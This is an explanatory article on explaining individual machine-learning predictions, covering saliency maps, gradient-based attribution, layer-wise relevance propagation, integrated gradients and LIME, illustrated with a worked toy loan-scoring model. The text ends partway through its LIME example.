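# Saliency maps and other explanations of single predictions: what they are for and whether they work

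## What it means to explain a single prediction

A single-prediction explanation, also called a local or per-instance explanation, is an account of what about a particular input led a machine-learning model to give a particular output. The model might use an applicant's income to compute a credit score, pixels to label an image, or a list of symptoms to estimate whether a patient has the flu. Researchers have developed many methods for producing these explanations since about 2010, but they still disagree about how far to rely on the results.

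The refused loan is one of two cases that come up often in this literature. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine a lender turning down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000. They would have the lender explain that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output.

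The other case is a photograph of a dobermann, which a network recognises with 95% confidence. *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*, a survey in the online magazine The Gradient, divides the photograph into nine squares and blacks them out one at a time. Hiding the top-centre square lowers the confidence to 67%, the largest drop of the nine, so that square gets the darkest red on a heat map over the picture. Such a heat map is called a saliency map, and it shows a feature attribution as a picture. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, said to show how much that feature contributed to one output.

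### A loan model small enough to check

Real models are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one that isn't. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 10·I + 20·I·J − 15·D

I is income, J is job security and D is debt, all in made-up units. The lender approves applicants who score at least 20. One applicant has I = J = D = 1, so she scores 10 + 20 − 15 = 15 and the lender refuses her. Many attribution methods measure each feature's contribution against a reference input. For images this is often a black picture, and for loans it might be an average applicant. In this model the reference applicant has I = J = D = 0 and scores 0.

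The middle term is awkward because job security earns points only in combination with income. The applicant's 20 points from that term belong to I and J jointly, and an attribution has to divide them even though the formula doesn't determine how.

The reason for a score can also differ from the reason for a refusal. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes predicting that someone will default from deciding not to lend, since a lender may accept a fairly high chance of default if the interest rate is high enough. In the toy case, the model produces the score of 15 and the lender's threshold produces the refusal. A lender with a threshold of 15 would approve the same applicant with the same score.

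### One prediction or the whole model

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, distinguished explaining a prediction from explaining a model. Most existing techniques ranked features by their usefulness across the whole training set, which they called an ensemble view. In their example, the points of one class fill a triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole data set, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them. The loan formula is similar. The applicant would lose 20 points if she lost her job security, but job security adds nothing to the score of a person with no income.

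Their larger example came from drug discovery. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, and tested it on another 4,512. They described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. One substructure, the epoxide, generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but not for steroids. Chemists had known since the 1980s that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic, but nobody had given the model that fact explicitly. A single ranking of features for all compounds would have hidden the exception.

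Baehrens and colleagues added that such explanations describe the model, which may not have captured the true situation. Wrong predictions can be explained just as right ones can. If an odd data point has distorted the model, the explanation will be distorted in the same way.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that a feature can matter near one input but not overall, or the reverse. They still propose to convey a model's general behaviour by showing people explanations of a few well-chosen predictions. Claiming that these examples convey how the model behaves in general goes much further than claiming to have explained each one.

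### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model that people can read. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) traces two such designs to the 1980s. A decision tree tests one variable at a time, and some trees are short enough for emergency crews to memorise. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each variable, so a reader can see from one curve how a change in age affects the predicted income. The toy loan model would also be additive without its I·J term.

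Deep neural networks have neither property. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) recounts that a deep network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error rate of 16.4% in the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Bau treats this as the moment when the field accepted that it could gain a lot of performance by using models that nobody had designed to be readable. Explanations of these models have to be post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) argues that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. The approximation can be poor, and much of the later dispute is about how to tell when it is.

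A model that needs explaining is usually called a "black box". *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) uses the term both for models whose internals the observer does not know and for models whose internals are known but make no sense to a human. A loan applicant usually faces the first problem because the model is secret, while an engineer who has all of a network's weights faces the second because the network is so large.

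The post-hoc methods fall into four families:

- Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input feature.
- Surrogate methods fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near the given input, and their close relatives compute Shapley values, where a feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could be added.
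- Counterfactual methods search for a change to the input that would have changed the output.
- Example-based methods point to training examples that resemble the input or that shaped the model's answer to it.

### How the methods arrived, and what their makers wanted from them

People wanted programs to justify their conclusions long before machine learning was widely used. Researchers worked on this for decades in rule-based expert systems, where an explanation could be the rule that was applied. Baehrens and colleagues wanted something comparable for any classifier. Their paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2009 and in a journal in 2010, was meant for practitioners who wanted to understand a classifier they had trained and for chemists deciding how to modify a promising compound.

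Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced saliency maps for deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their aims, modest by later standards, were to see what aspects of visual appearance a network had captured and to locate objects in pictures without training on object positions. They tested the second use in that year's ImageNet localisation contest and got an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the positions. They made no claims about users, trust or the law. Zeiler and Fergus, writing at about the same time, hoped that insight into networks would replace trial and error in designing them. They slid a grey square across each picture and watched the output. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, recalls the surprise of finding that the label "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face, since nobody had been sure that a classifier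 would focus on any small part of the image.

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers introduced many more methods and set broader goals for them. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed heat maps that human experts could use to verify a classification. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME around trust, and distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argued that the purpose depended on how good the system was. If it was weaker than people, explanations should help researchers find its failures; if it was about as good, they should give users appropriate trust; and if it was much better, as in chess or Go, they should teach people to make better decisions. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced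 SHAP, listed user trust, improvement of the model and understanding of the process being modelled as purposes of explanation.

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and that summer DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to fund research on explainable AI. In 2021 The Gradient listed the GDPR, along with debugging and user trust, as a reason for such research, on the grounds that the regulation requires some algorithmic decisions to be explainable. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation, but still recommended giving counterfactual explanations.

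Systematic doubt about saliency maps dates from 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether scrambling a network changes its maps. For several popular methods, the maps hardly changed. Attention later moved elsewhere for a different reason, the rise of large pretrained models. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that "interpretation" used to mean mostly saliency methods, but has since more often meant mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce its behaviour. They compare this shift to psychology's turn from stimulus and response to mental processes. They also regard the two approaches as complementary, since people in fields such as healthcare will still ask why a network gave a particular output.

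### Four jobs

The purposes in these papers overlap, but they sort fairly well by who is going to read the explanation.

A researcher or an auditor wants to understand the model. The explanation succeeds if she learns something true from it about how the model reaches its outputs. A natural test is whether she can then predict outputs she hasn't seen, which researchers call simulatability. For example, someone who understands the toy loan model can say that the refused applicant would score 30 without her debt, and −5 if she kept the debt and lost her job security.

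The applicant wants something else from an explanation. Under the GDPR, she is the data subject, the person whose data the lender processes, and the lender is the controller, which decides why and how to process it. Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation could do for her: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change to get a better result. They argue that an explanation can do all three without revealing the model's internal logic, which would help a controller protect its trade secrets. Such an explanation would succeed if she could act on it and doing so changed the lender's decision. Contesting a refusal may require more. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) links the question of why a lender refused someone to blame and responsibility, and advice on how to qualify later could leave her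 with no grounds for disputing the refusal.

Explanations can also help a person who makes decisions using the model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose program predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor weighs the list against her own knowledge. The explanation works if it helps her accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones better than she would with the prediction alone. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, but people can also reject correct ones. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* cites earlier findings that people who do not understand a system are reluctant to use it even when it is known to improve their decisions. Greater acceptance is therefore a poor measure by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues mention evidence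 that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations, but this is a benefit only if the recommendations are good.

Finally, developers want explanations to help them find faults. The typical fault is reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. They also describe their own classifier, which separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its explanations gave weight to words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) pools many single explanations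 so that an expert can see which features recur in mistakes. An explanation serves this purpose if a developer finds a fault she would otherwise have missed and can then repair it. Recognising a fault that somebody planted, or that the researchers already knew about, is an easier test.

An explanation's success for one purpose is little evidence that it will succeed for another. The £45,000 statement might be very useful to an applicant but useless to an engineer looking for a spurious cue. Similarly, an experiment in which doctors gain nothing from heat maps does not show that developers gain nothing from them.

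### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues grant that only the complete model could be completely faithful, and ask instead for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match how the model behaves near the input being explained. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

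An explanation can sound unreasonable and still be true of the model, or sound reasonable and be false. "Posting" is an absurd reason to call a text atheist, but the explanation was useful because the classifier really did use that word. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the model used her income and debt but not her job. She may well find this believable, but it is false, since she would have scored 20 points less without her job security.

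Faithfulness is harder to judge than plausibility, because for a real network nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that researchers first compared saliency methods by looking at the pictures, and quotes the SmoothGrad paper's reason for doing so, which was the lack of any ground truth. But if the best map is the one that most clearly outlines the dog, a method that outlines dogs regardless of what the network computes will score best. A similar worry applies to Lundberg and Lee, who count better agreement with human intuition as one of the merits of their method.

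How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. It must be very faithful to help someone understand a model or find its faults. For a doctor, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, because it could lead her to accept an error. The applicant needs less faithfulness, since her counterfactual can leave out nearly everything about how the model works as long as its one claim about the model is true. The lender can check that claim by running the model again with the income set to £45,000.

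## Explaining a network through its gradients

The gradient of a model's output is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the toy loan model, the slope for income is 10 + 20·J, the slope for job security is 20·I and the slope for debt is −15. The refused applicant has a value of 1 for every feature, so the gradient for her application is (30, 20, −15).

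Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works back from the output through the layers to find how the output depends on each weight. The same procedure can continue to the input and give the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. The main attraction of gradient methods is that these slopes come from the network itself, without fitting a second model or making altered inputs.

### A straight line near the input

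Simonyan and colleagues started from a case that is easy to explain. If a score is just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network's score is far from linear, but close to a particular image it is approximately

S(I) ≈ w·I + b

where I is now the image, written as a list of pixel values, w is the gradient at that image and b is a constant. They therefore treated w like the weights of a linear model. Each pixel of a colour image has three slopes, one per colour, and they drew the largest of the three in absolute value. A bright pixel on the resulting map is one that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot. The whole map takes one backward pass.

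Most image networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, so almost every input has a region around it in which the linear approximation is exact. Inside that region, the gradient fully describes how the score depends on the pixels. But the region may be tiny, and the gradient does not indicate its size.

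The paper's best evidence comes from the object-localisation contest. The saliency maps did not win, but they had a lower error rate than the 50.0% that the same group had scored a year earlier with a system trained on object positions. Simonyan and colleagues also needed a colour-segmentation program, because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The result suggests that the steepest slopes tend to lie on the object, but it is much weaker evidence that the map ranks the pixels within the object correctly.

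### Covering part of the picture

A more direct approach is to cover part of the image and see how the output changes. In the occlusion experiments of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering a Pomeranian's face with a grey square changed the predicted label to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the lettering produced the strongest response in the network's fifth layer, but the output depended most on the wheel, so a strong response inside a network can be a poor guide to what its output depends on.

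Unlike a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, occlusion measures the effect of a large one, but it is slow. Bau says it takes hundreds of runs for one image and notes that the choice of mask is arbitrary, since one could equally well blur the region or cover a circle. *The Gradient* adds that small patches may each make little difference when covered alone, and that the method ignores how regions depend on one another.

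### From slopes to contributions

A feature's slope doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the output. Someone with no debt still has a slope of −15 for debt, although debt hasn't lowered the model's output for her. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied each slope by the feature's value. The product estimates how much of the output would disappear if the feature were zero, and they found that using it improved saliency maps substantially.

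All of the refused applicant's features equal 1, so gradient times input again gives her (30, 20, −15). Each number correctly measures the effect of setting one feature to zero. Her score falls by 30 if that feature is income, falls by 20 if it is job security, and rises by 15 if it is debt. But the three numbers add up to 35, which is 20 more than her score of 15. The excess comes from the term 20·I·J, which disappears if either feature is zero, so gradient times input counts its 20 points twice, once for income and once for job security.

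Gupta and Arora (2019) show in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that gradient times input adds up exactly to the score in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a neuron adds to its inputs). This is because multiplying every input to such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The loan model doesn't behave like this, since doubling all three features takes the score from 15 to 70. Real networks usually have biases. For one such network, VGG-19, Gupta and Arora found on a randomly chosen image that the sum of the pixel scores still rose roughly in line with the output, though they had no theory to explain it.

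### Noise, and two objects in one picture

Raw gradients of image networks tend to look like scattered speckle, and several methods try to clean them up. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) wanted to see what neurons in the higher layers of a network responded to. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet did this by projecting a neuron's activity back onto the image, but it worked badly on networks without max-pooling layers (layers that keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood).

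The methods differ in how they pass the signal backward through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the ReLU was off when the network processed the image, and the deconvnet blocks negative signals. Springenberg and colleagues' guided backpropagation blocks the signal in either case, which removes the influence of neurons that lower the activation of interest. Its pictures were much sharper, whether or not the network used max-pooling.

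Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that guided backpropagation no longer produces a true gradient. They supported the method by pointing to the quality of its images, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful to the network. Neurons that lower a score also help determine it, so a method that discards them gives an incomplete explanation.

SmoothGrad (2017) deals with the speckle differently. According to The Gradient, the user adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. The average reflects the network's behaviour across a small neighbourhood of the image, which seems reasonable if the gradients change sharply between nearby inputs. The method requires one backward pass per copy.

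Grad-CAM addressed another defect. If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation highlights both animals even when the label in question is "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues solved this by stopping the backward pass at a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to some visual pattern. In Bau's notation, hₖ is channel k's grid, and its weight αₖ is the average slope of the class score over all positions in that grid. The heat map is then

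map = α₁·h₁ + α₂·h₂ + …

Suppose one channel responds to the cat and another to the dog. For the label "cat", the first channel has a large positive weight and the second a small or negative one, so the map covers the cat. Users normally choose the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. The maps are blurry because each cell of that layer's grid summarises a whole region. Bau points out that averaging the slopes has no simple theoretical justification, though it works well in practice.

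### Passing the score back through the network

Bach and colleagues thought the gradient at the input was the wrong starting point. They wanted to explain why a classifier's score is positive instead of zero, and the slope at a point has no direct relationship to the score there, just as you can't tell how high you are on a hillside from how steep it is. Following the gradient may also lead to a nearby peak with the same predicted label instead of towards the boundary where the prediction would change.

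Their alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), begins with the score itself and hands it down through the network. The output neuron's relevance is the score. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its total input:

relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is neuron i's weighted input to neuron j, zⱼ is the total input and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 12 and weighted inputs of 6, 3 and −1 passes down 9, 4.5 and −1.5. The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases absorb.

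The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If the same neuron had inputs of 5 and −4.9, it would pass down 600 and −588. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. One adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which loses some of the relevance (half of it in this example, if ε = 0.1). The other handles positive and negative inputs separately and lets the user choose how to weight each.

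LRP can show evidence against a label as well as for it, because relevance can be negative. Empty space can also count as evidence. For example, the lack of a 7's horizontal bar is part of the evidence that a handwritten digit is a 1. In photographs, Bach and colleagues found that blue sky seemed to contribute to the label "aeroplane", and that wood and plaster with a fur-like texture received positive relevance for "cat".

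The freedom to choose rules is also a weakness, because a rule can preserve the total without giving a sensible explanation. Bach and colleagues themselves give an example that assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, which is unrealistic for many problems.

Shrikumar and colleagues then showed that the basic version of LRP calculates gradient times input in a different order, provided that the activations are piecewise linear and the denominators include the biases. When relevance passes through two successive layers, the activation of the neuron between them appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves a product of weights, which is the gradient, times the input.

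### When the slope is zero

Gradient times input has a more serious problem than double counting, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has a single input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. It can happen whenever the input contains more evidence than is needed to produce the output, so that a little less would make no difference.

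The repairs described so far don't fix the zero attribution at x = 2. SmoothGrad still gives zero unless the noise is large enough to push some copies below x = 1. Guided backpropagation only blocks more of the signal. Basic LRP also gives zero, because the ReLU is off at x = 2 and the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to solve the problem. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, then passes the differences in activations back through the network. In the example, moving from the reference x = 0 to x = 2 lowers the ReLU's output from 1 to 0 and raises the network's output by 1, so x gets the full credit of 1. A later version, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also treats positive and negative contributions separately, which lets it find dependencies that other methods miss.

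Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT on a problem where they knew what the network should use. They generated DNA sequences 200 letters long and trained a network to detect whether the patterns GATA and CAGATG both appeared. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. This is better evidence than an attractive picture, though the task was artificial and the researchers chose it themselves.

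### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but stopped relying on its value at a single point. They draw a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x, compute the gradient all the way along it, and average. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In words, it is the distance the feature travels, multiplied by its average slope on the way. In the saturation example x travels a distance of 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second, which averages to ½, so x gets an attribution of 1.

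In the loan model, the path from the zero applicant passes through the points I = J = D = α. The slope for income there is 10 + 20α, which averages to 20. The slope for job security is 20α, which averages to 10, and the slope for debt is always −15. The attributions are therefore (20, 10, −15), which sum to her score of 15. This method splits the joint 20 points equally between income and job security.

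The method came out of a list of requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues had found that they couldn't evaluate attributions by experiment to their satisfaction. If deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the score, the explanation may be good, or the network may simply never have seen an image with holes in it. If a map highlights the leaf under a butterfly, the method may be at fault, or the network may really be using the leaf. So they set out properties, which they called axioms, that any good attribution should have:

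- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference.

Gradients fail sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in the output. Completeness guarantees sensitivity, since if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must account for the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness particularly desirable when the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance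 premiums.

DeepLIFT and LRP fail implementation invariance. The chain rule lets backpropagation combine slopes across layers and get the same answer however the layers are arranged, but it doesn't hold for the finite differences that DeepLIFT uses. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as a counterexample:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output as each other for every input, and at the point (3, 1) that output is 1. With zero as the reference, DeepLIFT's 2016 rules give attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

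Whether this is a fault seems to depend on who wants the explanation. If two lenders' models make the same decision about every applicant, the lenders should presumably give a refused applicant the same reasons. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that without the axiom, attributions may carry information about aspects of the network such as its architecture. An engineer studying how a network computes its output might want that information.

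### How much the axioms settle

The straight line is one of many possible paths. Raising the applicant's income first and her job security second would give income 10 points and job security 20. In the opposite order, income would get 30 and job security nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants to show that only path methods satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, give zero to features the function ignores, and explain a weighted sum of models by the same weighted sum of their attributions. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

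This uniqueness result is weaker than it sounds, because one can also average over several paths. Averaging over every order in which the features could change gives Shapley values, which can disagree with integrated gradients. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the reference is zero and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

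They also say that their method doesn't address interactions between features. In the loan example, an additive lender with the formula 20·I + 10·J − 15·D would give the same applicant the same score and attributions as the original lender. But if she lost her job security, the additive lender would score her at 5 and the original lender at −5.

### Choosing the reference and checking the sum

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions need a reference because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend a reference with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score being explained. The reference should also contain no signal of its own. A picture of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but using it as a reference would leave traces of the alteration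 in the attributions.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the usual black picture as its reference for images, though it says random noise would also qualify. Because the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, a pixel that is already black gets no attribution, however much the network relies on it. For a loan, the attributions also depend on whether the reference is an applicant with every input set to zero or an average applicant. Blur integrated gradients, a 2020 variant described by The Gradient, needs no separate reference picture because it follows a series of increasingly blurred copies of the image.

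In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right answer, and they advise developers to check the total. With their formula and 20 points, the loan attributions are (20.5, 10.5, −15), which sum to 16 instead of 15. With 300 points, the sum is 15.07. This check is useful and takes almost no computation, but it only tests the arithmetic.

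The most convincing application in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" is a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions to several atoms in the same molecule, even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which ought to matter. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number and types of bonds contributed identically. The explanation led to a fact about the network that someone could confirm independently. The paper also reports that a network for grading diabetic eye disease responded to the edges of lesions. This is plausible, but the paper offers no separate test of it.

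### Text and language models

A language network first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because a word can't be changed by a small amount but these numbers can, gradient methods compute an attribution for each number and add up the attributions for each token. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the reference. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

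They tried this on a network that classifies questions by the type of answer required. The method picked out "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, as expected, but also "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which is clearly a spurious cue. They also explained a translation system one output token at a time, and found that "und" depended mostly on "and" and "morgen" mostly on "morning". That system was so non-linear that the integral needed between 100 and 1,000 points. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to a document classifier and gives each word a score for or against every possible category.

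Current language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through attention layers. An attention layer computes a set of weights and uses them to average vectors derived from the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 against reading these weights as an explanation, because a token could influence the output by other routes. Attention was then usually an addition to an older kind of network, but the warning applies to transformers too, since they also carry each token's vector forward around the attention layer. The weights also don't show what the averaged vectors contain.

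Attention also creates difficulties for gradients. The attention weights come from the softmax function, which makes them add up to 1 and saturates. If a token's weight is 0.99, its slope with respect to the token's own attention score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The network may depend heavily on that token getting most of the attention, but the gradient through the weight will be close to zero.

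LRP can't be carried over unchanged either, because Bach and colleagues' rules apply directly to neurons that add up their inputs and then transform the sum. An attention layer multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the input, so a rule for it has to divide credit for a product, as with income and job security in the loan model. The rule can treat the weights as fixed and pass all the relevance through the vectors, but then the explanation leaves out why the model attended where it did. It can also share the relevance between the two factors. Shrikumar and colleagues' rule for products credits each factor with its own change multiplied by the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. For the 20·I·J term, this gives 10 points each.

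In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. They want researchers to report with every heat map the reference, the path and the rule for passing relevance back. They note that using a paraphrase as the reference for a sentence would measure something quite different from using a row of zeros.

Software is readily available, and Bau recommends the Inseq library for language models. However, these methods can require a lot of computation. Explaining each token of a 500-token reply separately, with 100 points on each path, takes 50,000 gradient computations. Every method in this family also requires access to the network's weights, so outsiders can use them on a model with published weights, but not on one that only lets them send inputs and read outputs.

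## Explaining any model from outside: LIME and Shapley values

An auditor checking the lender's model may have no access to its weights. If she can submit made-up applications and see the scores, she can still experiment by changing the income on the refused application and seeing how the score moves. LIME and the methods based on Shapley values turn experiments like this into a feature attribution. Researchers call these methods model-agnostic because they need only a model's outputs.

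### The case for needing only inputs and outputs

The obvious reason to explain a model from outside is that its internals may not be accessible. Some models also have no useful gradients. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Working from outside can make sense even with full access to the model, because the model affects the applicant only through its outputs. A method that uses only scores also has the implementation invariance that DeepLIFT lacks, apart from random variation in the sampling.

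Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, add several practical reasons for explaining models from outside. A developer can choose the most accurate model available, even if people can't read it. If she later replaces it, users keep the kind of explanation they already know, and she can compare two candidate models in the same format. The explanation can also use different features from those the model uses. In the paper's example, two classifiers classify the sentence "This is not bad.", one using single words and the other a numerical embedding of the whole sentence. Nobody can read the embedding, but both explanations are bar charts of words. For the second classifier, "not" and "bad" both count as positive, since the sentence is favourable only when they appear together.

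They also concede that explaining a model from outside has drawbacks. Explanations of neighbouring inputs can contradict each other, because a flexible model may use one feature in different ways. It is harder to feed a user's corrections back into the model. Where the law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however one explains it.

### How LIME works

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a surrogate model around one input. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, the procedure has five steps:

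1. Describe the input by a set of on/off switches, one for each part that a person would recognise. In a text, each switch is a word. In an image, it is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, which turns grey when switched off.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching off random parts.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
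5. Fit a weighted sum of a few switches to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fit minimises the loss

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of switches, f(z) is the model's output and g(z′) is the surrogate's. The weights come from a kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ is the width of the kernel. If σ is small, only copies very like the original count for much. LIME adds a penalty for complexity, which in the usual version simply forbids more than K non-zero coefficients. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so the program picks K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients by least squares.

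In one example from the LIME paper, an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric. The patches that LIME found for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. That explanation took about ten minutes to compute in 2016, while explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether its explanations are faithful using classifiers that relied on at most ten words to judge any one review of a book or DVD. These words were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. However, people can read models this simple without LIME. The test also checked only whether LIME found the right words, so the coefficients it gave them could still have been wrong.

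Switching parts of an input on and off can't capture some kinds of behaviour. If a network calls sepia photographs "retro", for example, no set of patches can express that. The surrogate will also be poor if the model's output curves sharply near the input, though LIME can measure the misfit on its own samples and report it. A text with 100 different words has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of switches, so LIME can only sample them, and two runs may give different explanations because they use different samples. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

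### LIME on the loan model

The loan model has only three features, so LIME can use all eight combinations and needn't sample. Suppose that switching a feature off sets it to zero. The scores are then:

| Features switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 10 |
| Job security | 0 |
| Debt | −15 |
| Income, job security | 30 |
| Income, debt | −5 |
| Job security, debt | −15 |
| All three | 15 |

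If all eight count equally, the best-fitting surrogate is

g = −5 + 20·I + 10·J − 15·D

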